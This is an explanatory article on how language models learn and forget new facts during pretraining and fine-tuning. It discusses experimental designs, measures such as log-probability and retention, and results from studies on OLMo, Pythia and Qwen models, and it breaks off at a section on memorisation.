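# How Language Models Acquire New Facts: What Behavioural Studies Show and What They Cannot

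## What does it mean to study a model's learning from its behaviour?

Behavioural interpretability is the study of an AI model through its inputs and outputs, without looking at the computation in between. Much of what researchers know about how language models acquire facts comes from this kind of study. They take a model that has completed most or all of its training, train it further on facts that were not in its earlier training data, and track how its answers change, first during that training and then while the model trains on something else. The results need careful interpretation, because a model's probabilities can shift towards a fact long before its answers do, and a model that recites a fact perfectly may fail a question that words the fact differently.

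### How a language model learns from text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities.

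The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that training sets. For each token of a training text, the training program computes a loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The program then calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

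new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

That is one gradient update, though in practice each update averages over a batch of many texts. If a batch contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the update makes "Paris" slightly more probable after "The capital of France is". Nobody writes facts into the model directly, and its knowledge of France is the combined effect of many such small changes.

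Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The openly available Pythia models, which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, were trained on 300 billion tokens in 143,000 updates of about 2.1 million tokens each. Pythia's developers also released 154 checkpoints per model, which are copies saved at different points in training, so anyone can test what the model could do at an earlier stage.

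In continued pretraining, an already pretrained model keeps predicting the next token, now on new text. The amount varies widely between models. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), the medical model MedGemma had no continued pretraining on text, while the scientific model Intern-S1 had 5 trillion tokens of it. Fine-tuning uses a smaller and more targeted dataset. In the most common form, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes, a developer supplies prompts with the correct responses, and the updates make those responses more probable. The distinction between continued pretraining and fine-tuning is loose, since the underlying arithmetic is identical and some researchers fine-tune on plain sentences with no questions in them.

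Full fine-tuning changes every weight of a model, which takes a lot of memory if the model is large, so many experimenters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA, up to a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 hold 128,000 in total, less than one per cent of that. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, used LoRA to teach invented facts to models of the Qwen3 family, one at a time. They trained a new pair of thin matrices for each fact and merged it into the weights before teaching the next. They also repeated parts of the experiment with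 full fine-tuning, which helps show whether a result is peculiar to LoRA.

### Where behaviour ends

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define behavioural interpretability formally. Let f_θ be the function that a model with weights θ computes. Behavioural interpretability treats the model as a black box and studies pairs (x, f_θ(x)) of inputs and outputs, with x drawn from a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability examines the internal computations that lead from x to f_θ(x). *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) divides the field similarly. It lists among behavioural techniques the analysis of minimal pairs, in which researchers compare a model's outputs for two inputs that differ in one small respect. Tigges and colleagues stress that behavioural interpretability describes what a model does "without making claims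 about its implementation".

A language model's immediate output is a list of probabilities for the next token. Its behaviour therefore includes its answers and its log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to pieces of text). It also includes the training loss, which is computed from the same probabilities. Behaviour does not include activations, the intermediate numbers computed between input and output, or anything researchers build from them, such as linear probes and circuits. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether some piece of information is present there. A circuit is a small part of the model's computation that reproduces most of its performance on one task. Many behavioural papers also use "probe" to mean a question or unfinished sentence that tests whether the model has learned a fact, but "test prompt" avoids confusion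 with linear probes.

Studying only behaviour leaves a model's internal workings unexplained. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) make this point in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* before turning to circuits, writing that earlier research on knowledge acquisition "characterizes model behavior without revealing insights into the internal workings". They cite as an example the experiment in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024). The description is fair. Two models can produce identical outputs through very different computations, as Barez and colleagues note, and no number of test prompts drawn from the range where the outputs agree will tell the models apart. A behavioural study can establish that a model answers 40 per cent of reworded questions about a fact correctly after a certain kind of training, but not where in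 the network the fact is stored, or whether it is stored in any particular place.

Studying a model's internal workings also depends on studying its behaviour. Tigges and colleagues begin their analysis of circuits with purely behavioural tests, on the grounds that nobody can understand how a model performs a task without first knowing how well it performs it.

### The design that these studies share

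Chang and colleagues' experiment is a good example. To test facts that no model could already have learned, they had GPT-4 write passages about fictional but realistic things, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. For each passage they prepared fifteen test prompts, 1,800 in all, each a sentence with its ending removed. Five of the fifteen use sentences taken directly from the passage. These test memorisation, the ability to reproduce a fact in the wording of the training text. The other ten test generalisation, the ability to produce or use the fact in wordings and inferences that the training text did not contain. Five of these paraphrase sentences from the passage, and five require combining information from several of its sentences.

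Chang and colleagues then took checkpoints of OLMo, a model whose training data and intermediate states are public, and resumed pretraining exactly where it had stopped. The only difference was that they replaced part of a batch with the invented passages every 100 updates. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, some ten times in different paraphrases, and some once. After the last injection, ordinary pretraining continued. They measured the log-probability of the missing endings at every update throughout, so they could see when the model learned each fact and how much it later retained.

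The basic procedure is to choose facts the model cannot know, test it on them, train it on them, test it again, then train it on other data and test it a third time. Hardly any study follows these steps exactly, but most use some variation of them.

Testing the model before training is essential but easy to overlook. O'Neill and colleagues asked the untouched model their questions and found that it answered 4 per cent correctly, by chance or by lucky inference. When they also gave it each fact in the prompt, right next to the question, it answered 91 per cent correctly. A trained model's score can be judged against these two figures. A score of 70 per cent, for example, is most of the way from 4 to 91. The last nine points, from 91 to 100, are probably out of reach for reasons unrelated to memory, such as awkward questions or grading mistakes.

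Test wordings also have to stay out of the training data, or the experiment measures only recitation. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) trains the model on twelve phrasings of each new fact and tests it on three others. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) also changes the format between training and test. Its models train on ten plain sentences per fact, such as one stating that a cure for an invented disease is "Hoibalbali", and see no questions of any kind until the test.

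The studies differ most in the later training, which makes their figures for forgetting hard to compare. Chang and colleagues went back to ordinary pretraining text, Davidson and colleagues switched to a set of unrelated facts, and O'Neill and colleagues trained on more invented facts, up to twenty in a row. Losing a fact while training on a broad mixture of web text is rather different from losing it while training on nineteen other invented facts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* instead tracks facts the model already knew. The experimenters collected 1,106 facts that a small OLMo model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and tested recall on the 422 whose answers do not appear in the prompt, where the model cannot simply copy them.

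### Choosing facts that the model cannot know

Everything in this design rests on the facts being new, and there are three common ways to find new ones.

Researchers most often use invented facts to study learning, mainly because nobody can say how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues explain that pretraining corpora are so large that a given fact's prevalence is hard to estimate even with full access to the data. A common workaround is to count mentions of the person or place the fact is about. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that this overcounts, since a text can mention someone without stating the fact. Experimenters know exactly how often an invented fact appears because they put every copy in the data themselves.

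The weakness of invented facts is that they can be odd in ways that affect learning. For example, O'Neill and colleagues used one about a metal that melts when it gets colder. Most of their facts contradict general knowledge by design, and they list this as a limitation of their study, because fine-tuning is known to work differently on facts that conflict with what a model has already learned. An invented fact such as the birthplace of a person who does not exist avoids the conflict, but the model has no existing knowledge to connect it to. Ou and colleagues found that models learn new facts more readily about things they already have some knowledge of than about things entirely new to them. In practice, most of what people would want to teach a model concerns things it already knows something about, so experiments with entirely new subjects may make learning look harder than it usually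 is.

Events after a model's training cut-off, the date its training data end, provide facts that are both new to the model and true. For *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected about 2,000 Associated Press articles from September 2024, used GPT-4o to turn them into questions, and removed every question that GPT-4o could already answer, which left 277. Such questions are much closer to real use than questions about Zorgon. But news is partly predictable, and a model may correctly predict the result of a lopsided election without having been trained on reports of it. The filter only partly solves this problem, because it was based on GPT-4o's answers and Wu and colleagues also tested four other models. A model whose training data run into 2025 may well have been trained on these articles, so each new generation of models needs new questions.

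The third option is to take real facts and keep those that the model gets wrong. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* does this with 1,415 facts about products and their manufacturers, alongside a set of up to 1,000 invented people, so that the experimenters can check whether a result holds for both. Real facts come in natural wording and in any quantity, but a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model doesn't know the fact. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) points out that the facts in standard question-answering benchmarks are not necessarily new to a model. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), some facts were latent, meaning that they were already in the pretrained model but greedy decoding did not reliably produce them. Latency was the strongest predictor of fast learning. The model had finished learning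 the latent facts by the tenth pass through the training data, and was still acquiring the others at the twentieth. An experimenter who mixes the two kinds will credit the training with teaching facts that it only made easier to retrieve. Asking each question many times and sorting the facts by how often the model succeeds, as in the SliCK categories of known and unknown facts, reduces this problem without quite removing it.

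Invented facts seem the best of the three for studying how learning works, because only they let researchers control the model's exposure to each fact, but they may be misleading about how well a method will work on next month's news.

### Choosing what to measure

The easiest measure to obtain is the training loss, which the program computes anyway, but it is also the least informative about facts. It is measured on the exact sentences in the training data, so it falls when a model memorises them, whether or not the model can use their content in any other way. More surprisingly, Davidson and colleagues found that the loss curve did not reveal a period in which models could recognise a fact as true but could not yet produce it. The loss fell smoothly before, during and after this period.

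Log-probability on test prompts is a much finer instrument. A made-up example shows why. Suppose that before training a model gives the correct answer to some question a probability of 0.001, and after training a probability of 0.02. In natural logarithms the gain is

ln 0.02 − ln 0.001 = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

Suppose also that the model's most probable answer is a wrong name with a probability of 0.30. Under greedy decoding, the model gives that name both before and after training, so a test that scores only the answers would detect no learning. Yet the right answer has become twenty times as likely, and under sampling it would now appear about once in 50 attempts instead of once in 1,000. If more training raises its probability to 0.35, a further gain of about 2.9 in log-probability, it overtakes the wrong name and the model's answer changes. Someone who watched only the answers would report a long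 period of no progress followed by sudden success, even though the log-probability rose by nearly the same amount in both stages.

The same scale gives a natural measure of retention, which is how much of the learning survives later training:

retention = (log-probability later − log-probability before) / (log-probability just after training − log-probability before)

If later training on other text lowers the probability in the example from 0.02 to 0.005, then ln 5 ≈ 1.6 of the original 3.0 remains, or about 54 per cent. Both Chang and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues use a ratio of this form. Its weakness is that it refers to only one particular string of words. O'Neill and colleagues, who tracked a single standard sentence for each fact, found that the sentence sometimes stayed well above its original probability even though the model failed every question about the fact. They note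 that this does not show that the model could still be brought to give the answer. A raised log-probability is evidence that training left a trace, but it does not show whether the trace is useful.

An exact-answer test is closest to what a user would notice. The model has to produce the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. But Wu and colleagues found that plain string matching rejects many correct responses over stray spaces or formatting. Some researchers therefore check only the first token of the answer. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* counts a success when the correct first token is the most probable in the whole vocabulary, while Ou and colleagues accept it anywhere in the top ten. First tokens are quick to check, but they can't distinguish answers that begin alike, such as "New York" and "New Delhi". This is presumably why *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*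 uses new answers that share no first token with the old ones.

Recognition asks less of the model. It gets a statement and has to say whether it is true, or it gets several answers and has to choose. The obvious danger is a model that says yes to everything. Davidson and colleagues guard against this by asking about false statements as well and scoring

(1 − α) × share of true statements accepted + α × share of false statements rejected

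where α is the proportion of false statements that a user would put to the model. They mostly set α to 0.5, so that a model which always says yes scores exactly one half. Much also depends on how the false statements look. It is far easier to reject "The capital of France is Banana" than "The capital of France is London". And even a yes-or-no question needs its baseline. Wu and colleagues asked models whether invented people weighed more than 150 pounds and the like. GPT-4o mini improved from 38 per cent to 45 per cent after fine-tuning, which sounds like a little learning until one remembers that a coin would score about 50.

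Finally, another language model can judge whether the response matches the reference answer. This method handles rewording, extra sentences and answers that repeat without stopping, and nearly all the recent studies use it for free-form answers. However, the results can depend heavily on what the grader is told to accept. O'Neill and colleagues graded every answer by both a lenient and a strict standard. One question asked whether a vessel made of their peculiar metal would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that replied only that the metal melts below −10 °C passed the lenient standard but failed the strict one, because it had stated the fact without drawing the conclusion. For some kinds of training, scores under the two standards differed by more than 25 percentage points. O'Neill and colleagues had one model grade the answers and a second confirm the grades, which is a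 sensible precaution, although two graders can share a bias.

None of these measures is right in every case. A figure for "facts learned" means little without knowing which measure produced it, and the more convincing studies report at least two measures.

### Why researchers work from the outside

The most obvious reason to study behaviour is that testing it takes little computation. A behavioural test needs only a forward pass (one run of the model on one input) and a comparison with a reference answer. Barez and colleagues describe such tests as typically fast, inexpensive and scalable. This allowed Chang and colleagues to run 1,800 prompts after every update. Training can still be expensive, but an internal analysis would need the same training and then further computation.

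That extra computation grows quickly with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues tested the behaviour of Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, but left the two largest out of the search for circuits because it would have taken too much computation. Ou and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion weights, partly for the same reason and partly because their method of finding circuits did not suit the design of larger models. Behavioural studies of new facts routinely use models several times larger than Ou and colleagues' limit. Chang and colleagues went up to 7 billion weights and Davidson and colleagues to 14 billion, and the tests themselves set no upper limit on size.

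People outside the companies that build the leading closed models can study them only through their behaviour, because they have no access to weights or activations. Until recently, they could still run the full experiment, including training, through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. Wu and colleagues did so with three GPT models and two Gemini models, using up to 30 passes over the training questions. They could not choose the training method, and OpenAI's documentation did not specify whether its service used LoRA. The GPT models memorised nearly everything and the Gemini models hardly anything, but outsiders cannot tell whether the difference comes from the models or the services.

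Without a fine-tuning service, outsiders can only ask a model questions and compare its answers on facts that are likely to have appeared in its training data at different rates. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They assumed that the web contains far more text about closing prices than about lottery numbers, and more about recent years than about early ones. The assumption is reasonable, but it only supports a guess about which facts appeared more often in training, without showing how many times each one appeared.

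More of the work on closed models will probably have to take this form. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to create new training jobs. Outsiders will still be able to query OpenAI's models, but to teach a model a fact and observe the result, they will need a model whose weights they can download or another company's fine-tuning service.

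## What happens when a model reads a new fact?

When a training batch contains a new fact, the probability the model assigns to it rises within a few dozen updates and then starts to fall. If the fact appears again before the gain has disappeared, the next rise starts from a higher level. Chang and colleagues tracked this pattern update by update in an experiment with invented passages, and several later studies have reused their passages, their measures or both.

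### Rise, fall, rise

Chang and colleagues started from six checkpoints of OLMo, three from a model with 1 billion weights and three from one with 7 billion, taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. They restored the weights, the learning rate (the step size of each update, which OLMo's developers lowered as pretraining went on) and the state of the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so a single passage was a tiny part of its batch.

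Each of the three schedules (ten identical repeats, ten paraphrases or a single exposure) had its own forty passages. The injections stopped after 1,000 updates, and the models trained on ordinary text for another 1,500.

The log-probability of the missing words in the test prompts rose sharply with every exposure and fell between exposures. It rose most for prompts in the exact wording of the passage, less for paraphrased prompts, and least for prompts that combine information from several sentences, such as one asking for the name of the treaty that came out of Martian diplomacy with Jupiter's moons. The falls were smaller than the rises, so the log-probability increased overall across ten exposures. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a fact by accumulating many small gains, each of which it partly loses.

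To put numbers on this, let ℓ(q, t) be the log-probability that the model gives to the missing words of test prompt q just before update t, and let t_i be the update in which it trains on the passage for the i-th time. The effect of that update takes a while to arrive in full, because the optimiser has momentum: it moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. A gradient's share in that average shrinks by a tenth with each update, and after 50 updates it is down to 0.9^50, or about half a per cent. Chang and colleagues therefore look for the highest point within 50 updates of the exposure and call it the local acquisition maximum:

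t_max(i) = the update t, with t_i < t ≤ t_i + 50, at which ℓ(q, t) is highest

Effectivity is the height of the rise:

effectivity = ℓ(q, t_max(i)) − ℓ(q, t_i)

Retainability is the paper's name for the retention ratio when the gain is measured between the point just before the first exposure and the last local acquisition maximum. It is 1 at that maximum and 0 once the whole gain is lost.

Log-probabilities fluctuate from one update to the next, so the highest of fifty values is partly luck, and picking it exaggerates both the rise to that value and the drop just after it. This distorts comparisons between models less, provided that the models fluctuate about equally. The early 1B checkpoint fluctuated so much more than the others that Chang and colleagues left most of its forgetting rates out of their results.

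The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, even when both trained at the same learning rate. The gains were no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion, even when Chang and colleagues trained all three 7B checkpoints at one constant learning rate. They suggest that models trained on more text learn more facts because they are exposed to more of them, more often, while the amount learned from each exposure stays about the same. The study did not cover the earliest part of pretraining, when there can be a plateau before models learn individual facts.

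### How fast the gain fades

Plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates since the last peak, retainability falls in roughly a straight line. Chang and colleagues write this as

change in retainability ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are two times after the peak and a is the decay constant. For the middle 7B checkpoint and prompts in the exact wording, a is 0.25 for repeated passages and 0.21 for paraphrased ones.

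The equation doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, which matters because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3 and the base-10 logarithm is 1. The appendix shows that it is base 10. Chang and colleagues extend each line there to the point where retainability reaches zero, and give that point as the logarithm of a number of tokens. For repeated passages it is 11.02. If this were a natural logarithm, it would mean about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch, but the gains clearly lasted for hundreds of batches. In base 10 it means about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates, which fits the measured slope.

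The model loses a quarter of its original gain with every tenfold increase in the number of updates. On the fitted line, about 60 per cent of the gain is left after 100 updates, 35 per cent after 1,000 and 10 per cent after 10,000. Most of the loss comes in the first thousand updates, and the rest of the gain fades slowly.

Chang and colleagues call this relationship a power law, but their equation describes a logarithmic decline. Under a power law, retention would shrink by the same factor with each tenfold increase in updates and would never reach zero. A power law that gives 60 per cent after 100 updates and 35 per cent after 1,000 would still leave about 16 per cent after 25,000, when the logarithmic decline reaches zero. The measurements end roughly 1,500 updates after the last injection, too early to tell the two curves apart with much confidence. The point of complete loss is extrapolated,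 and lies more than ten times as many updates out as the last measurement.

The decay constants for the middle 7B checkpoint also show what happened when Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128:

| Test prompt | Repeats, batch of 2,048 | Paraphrases, batch of 2,048 | Repeats, batch of 128 | Paraphrases, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
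| Paraphrased sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combination of sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The late 7B checkpoint forgot repeated passages more slowly, with a constant of 0.20 for exact wording. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its lower learning rate, since the advantage vanished when all checkpoints trained at the same rate. A lower rate makes each update smaller, so it overwrites less of what the model has learned. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports the same dependence in a retrieval model, which responds to a search query by generating the identifier of a web page. The model's forgetting tracked the sum of the learning rates of all later updates. The number of later updates predicted forgetting poorly, and training pairs followed by 5,900 more updates at a very low rate were remembered as well as pairs from later in the run.

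A changing learning rate can hide forgetting. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, during which the learning rate falls steadily to zero, and added thousands of documents that the model had not seen. They compared the result with the developers' original run, which used the same data without those documents. In the finished model, the likelihood of a document seen once had risen by about as much whether it came early or late, as if the model had forgotten nothing. Earlier checkpoints showed that the gain for documents from the first 4,000 updates had peaked at 0.084 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability), of which 21 per cent remained at the end. For documents from after update 20,000, the gain had peaked at only 0.022 but 82 per cent remained, so the lower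 peak and better retention cancelled out. Banaei and colleagues measured the likelihood of whole documents, and the facts in those documents may behave differently.

### Batch size and rewording

In the smaller batches, each passage made up sixteen times as large a share of the text, and the gains were generally larger but faded faster. For passages repeated word for word, the fitted line reaches zero after about 2.8 billion tokens, compared with 105 billion for the larger batches.

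Most of this 37-fold difference comes from counting in tokens, because the small batch uses only a sixteenth as many tokens per update. Counted in updates, the point of complete loss falls from about 25,000 with the large batch to about 10,750 with the small one, a factor of 2.3. Tokens are still the better unit for asking how rare a fact can be, because a fact's frequency per token doesn't depend on batch size. By that measure large batches do seem to protect rare facts, but the evidence is thin. Chang and colleagues tried only two batch sizes, restarted the optimiser for the small one and kept the original learning rate, although smaller batches usually need a lower one.

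Chang and colleagues' results on rewording are also less clear than they first appear. Repeated passages produced larger rises than paraphrased ones, even on paraphrased prompts, but those rises faded faster, and the two schedules were about level by update 2,000. Chang and colleagues take the faster fading as one reason why removing duplicate texts from the training data produces better models. However, the two schedules used different sets of forty passages, and the difference in decay is small. It disappears with batches of 128, and at the middle checkpoint of the 1B model the rises from paraphrased passages faded faster.

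Others, notably Allen-Zhu and Li, had found that paraphrasing helps a great deal. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* offers an explanation for the conflict. In that study, an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights trained on the same documents at every update, in batches of 64. When the text was repeated word for word, the model's performance on questions that require inference improved for about 20 exposures and then collapsed. With nine paraphrases in rotation, it kept improving until about the fortieth exposure. In batches of 256, repeated text did nearly as well as paraphrases, probably because the larger amount of general text in each batch already kept the model from overfitting, or fitting the exact words at the expense of everything else. Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048, while Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96. Chang and colleagues also stopped after ten exposures,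 well before repetition did harm in the batches of 64.

### Why rare facts might never stick

Chang and colleagues use the decay to explain why language models know so little about obscure subjects. If a fact appears in the training text at regular intervals shorter than the time a gain takes to vanish, each exposure builds on what is left of the earlier ones, and the right answer may eventually become the most probable one. If the intervals are longer, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, and no amount of further pretraining will help. They call the critical interval the learnability threshold. If it were 105 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear about fourteen times, evenly spread, in a run of 1.5 trillion tokens.

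They present this as a hypothesis. They repeated their passages every 100 updates, so they never tested a fact at intervals near the supposed threshold. They warn that the true threshold may differ from their estimates, and that it probably varies with the kind of fact and with how many related facts the data contain. They also didn't check whether the accumulated probability led the models to produce the facts as answers. The hypothesis also assumes that the straight line continues down to zero. If forgetting followed a power law instead, some trace of every exposure would remain, and no interval would be too long.

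Even well within the threshold, gains may not build up indefinitely. In a simplified example where each exposure adds one unit of log-probability and each gap erases 40 per cent of the accumulated gain, the peaks reach 1, 1.6, 1.96 and so on, towards a ceiling of 2.5. If longer gaps erase 90 per cent, the ceiling is 1.1. A rare fact therefore levels off lower than a common one, and whether the model ever gives it as an answer depends on how improbable the answer was to begin with. In this picture, facts become gradually harder to learn as they get rarer, and no particular interval separates the learnable facts from the rest.

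The available evidence fits a gradual effect at least as well as a sharp threshold. Banaei and colleagues inserted some documents up to 32 times, and the gain grew in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.726 for 32. Documents from the first 4,000 updates kept part of their gain after more than 40 billion further tokens. Chang and colleagues' lines for exact repeats reach zero at about 40 billion tokens for the middle 1B checkpoint and 60 billion for the late one, though the falling learning rate in Banaei and colleagues' newer experiment will have slowed the loss. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about 2,048 invented facts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents tools for relating what a model knows to its pretraining data, also shows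 better recall of frequent facts. Frequency matters in all these results, but an experiment designed to find a threshold would have to space exposures tens of billions of tokens apart.

### Does learning get harder as pretraining goes on?

Chang and colleagues found that later checkpoints learned new facts about as well as earlier ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, report that later checkpoints learn less and forget more.

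Their explanation draws on the model's internals. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies a large number of stored vectors by coefficients that depend on the input and adds up the results. Kim and colleagues treat these vectors as the model's memory. They average the size of each coefficient over many texts and divide by the total, so that each vector i has a share p_i and the shares add up to 1. The knowledge entropy of a layer is then

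H = −Σ p_i × ln p_i

and the knowledge entropy of the model is the sum over its layers. It is high when the model draws on many vectors about equally. With four vectors and equal shares, H is 1.39. If one vector has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, it is 0.17. In OLMo it fell throughout pretraining. Since the gradient for each vector is proportional to its coefficient, a model that relies on few vectors also concentrates its updates on them, and Kim and colleagues argue that it therefore keeps overwriting the same places.

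To test this, they trained OLMo checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, with Chang and colleagues' fictional passages mixed in. They measured the percentage improvement in average log-probability on the test prompts from the start to the end of this training. The results below are for the 1B model, and the token counts assume 4.2 million tokens per update.

| Checkpoint (updates) | Approximate tokens seen | Improvement at learning rate 0.0004 | Improvement at learning rate 0.0001 |
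|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 0.5 trillion | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| 369,000 | 1.5 trillion | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| 554,000 | 2.3 trillion | 21.4% | 23.7% |
| 738,000 | 3.1 trillion | 18.8% | 22.6% |

For this model, the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Chang and colleagues tested no checkpoints beyond 1.5 trillion tokens, and Kim and colleagues also found almost no change between 0.5 and 1.5 trillion in their main setting. The decline they found comes in later checkpoints, and there is no clear decline at the lower learning rate.

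The two studies also measure different things. Chang and colleagues continued the original pretraining, with its own text and learning rate, and measured the rise directly after each exposure. Kim and colleagues switched to a new kind of text, started a new learning-rate schedule and measured what remained at the end, so their figure combines learning with later forgetting. The forgetting can outweigh the learning. In their last checkpoint, passages that appeared only once ended up with a lower log-probability than before training. A late checkpoint might therefore learn as much from each exposure as an early one but lose more of it when training resumes at a high learning rate. Chang and colleagues' runs at a constant learning rate provide weak and mixed evidence for this. The decay constant for exact wording rose from 0.29 in the early checkpoint to 0.35 in the late one, but for prompts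 that combine sentences it fell slightly.

The evidence that knowledge entropy is the cause is suggestive. It correlates with the improvement at 0.94, but any two quantities that both fall during pretraining will correlate strongly. Kim and colleagues ran a more informative test, scaling up the weights behind the least active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint. The checkpoint then learned more and forgot less, but it still did worse than an ordinary mid-pretraining checkpoint with similar entropy. The same treatment made earlier checkpoints worse. Low entropy may therefore be part of the problem, but raising it does not fully restore the model's earlier ability to learn and retain facts.

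Adjusting the learning rate seems more practical for someone who wants to add facts to a finished model. At a rate of 0.0001, the final checkpoint improved by 22.6 per cent on the new facts, compared with 18.8 per cent at 0.0004, and its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 7.3 per cent instead of 19.5 per cent.

### When the loss falls and the facts do not follow

Developers usually judge continued pretraining by the loss, or by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested whether factual learning tracks the loss. They used LoRA to train three models for ten passes on up-to-date versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages connected with 100 people and places. OLMo's pretraining data had included older versions of the pages, so mainly the content was new to that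 model, rather than the style. After each pass, they asked ten questions about each person or place and scored how many words of the correct answer appeared in the response.

OLMo 7B scored 41 per cent before training, 45 per cent after the second pass and 35 per cent after the tenth. Its perplexity kept improving, from 8.28 after the second pass to 7.65 after the tenth, so choosing a checkpoint by perplexity would have meant choosing the last one, which had the lowest score. Llama 8B ended at 51 per cent, one point below where it started, although its perplexity fell further than OLMo's.

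Mousavi and colleagues describe the learning as unstable in every model, but in their own figures Llama 1B's recall rose from 30 to 40 per cent by the fourth pass and was still at 40 after the tenth. The model lost its gains only in a separate run of 100 passes over the 100 main pages, where recall peaked at about 38 per cent between the third and fifth passes and then fell to between 20 and 23. They also found that the circuit Llama 1B uses to name heads of state changed heavily during the first pass and kept changing, and they offer this as the reason why models gain and lose facts. The difficulty with this explanation is that Llama 1B's average recall held up better than any other model's over the ten passes.

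The falling scores also differ somewhat from what Chang and colleagues observed. In their experiment, the log-probability fell while the passage was absent, whereas here the models saw every page again on every pass. Overfitting is a likely cause, since Mousavi and colleagues used batches of two and mixed in no general text, an extreme version of the conditions under which repeated text did harm in OLMo 2. The questions also cover whole Wikipedia pages, including much that the models already knew. When OLMo drops below its starting score, it must be losing old answers, and the average does not show how many of the new facts it also lost.

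Mousavi and colleagues also conclude that models learn mainly about people and places that were already frequent in the pretraining data. That conclusion depends on their measure, which counts an entity as learned when its score passes 60 per cent. Less frequent entities start further below that threshold, but Llama 1B's average score rose almost as much for them (9 points) as for frequent entities (10 points).

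A falling loss can also hide forgetting because most of the tokens in a text have little to do with facts. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on one collection of web text and then on another. Its perplexity on the first collection kept improving during training on the second, presumably because the model was still getting better at common words and ordinary sentences. They then selected passages about people, places and other entities that appeared often in the first collection but rarely in the second. In one test, they gave the model the 32 tokens before an entity's name and checked whether the name appeared in the next 32 tokens it generated. Performance dropped markedly when training switched to the second collection, and recovered slowly.

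Liao and colleagues then trained the model on selected passages up to 100 times in a row before returning to ordinary pretraining. Recall fell steeply after the return, even though the later text came from the same sources. Five passes every 1,000 updates worked better than 100 passes at once, and both the peaks and the low points of recall rose over successive rounds, much like the sawtooth in OLMo. A similar scheme applied to pretraining as a whole used 5 per cent more computation but raised the share of names that the model produced correctly only from 0.53 to 0.55 per cent. A model tested right after training on the test passages themselves produced 1.4 per cent correctly.

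## Can a model use a new fact that it can recite?

A model can complete a sentence from its training data word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about the fact it states. Early research on memorisation dealt mainly with recitation, largely because a model that reproduces its training text may reveal private information, such as someone's phone number. Testing whether a model can use the text in other ways requires a different kind of experiment.

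### Reciting a text

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights and measured

memorisation = positions where the model's most probable token is the real next token / all positions

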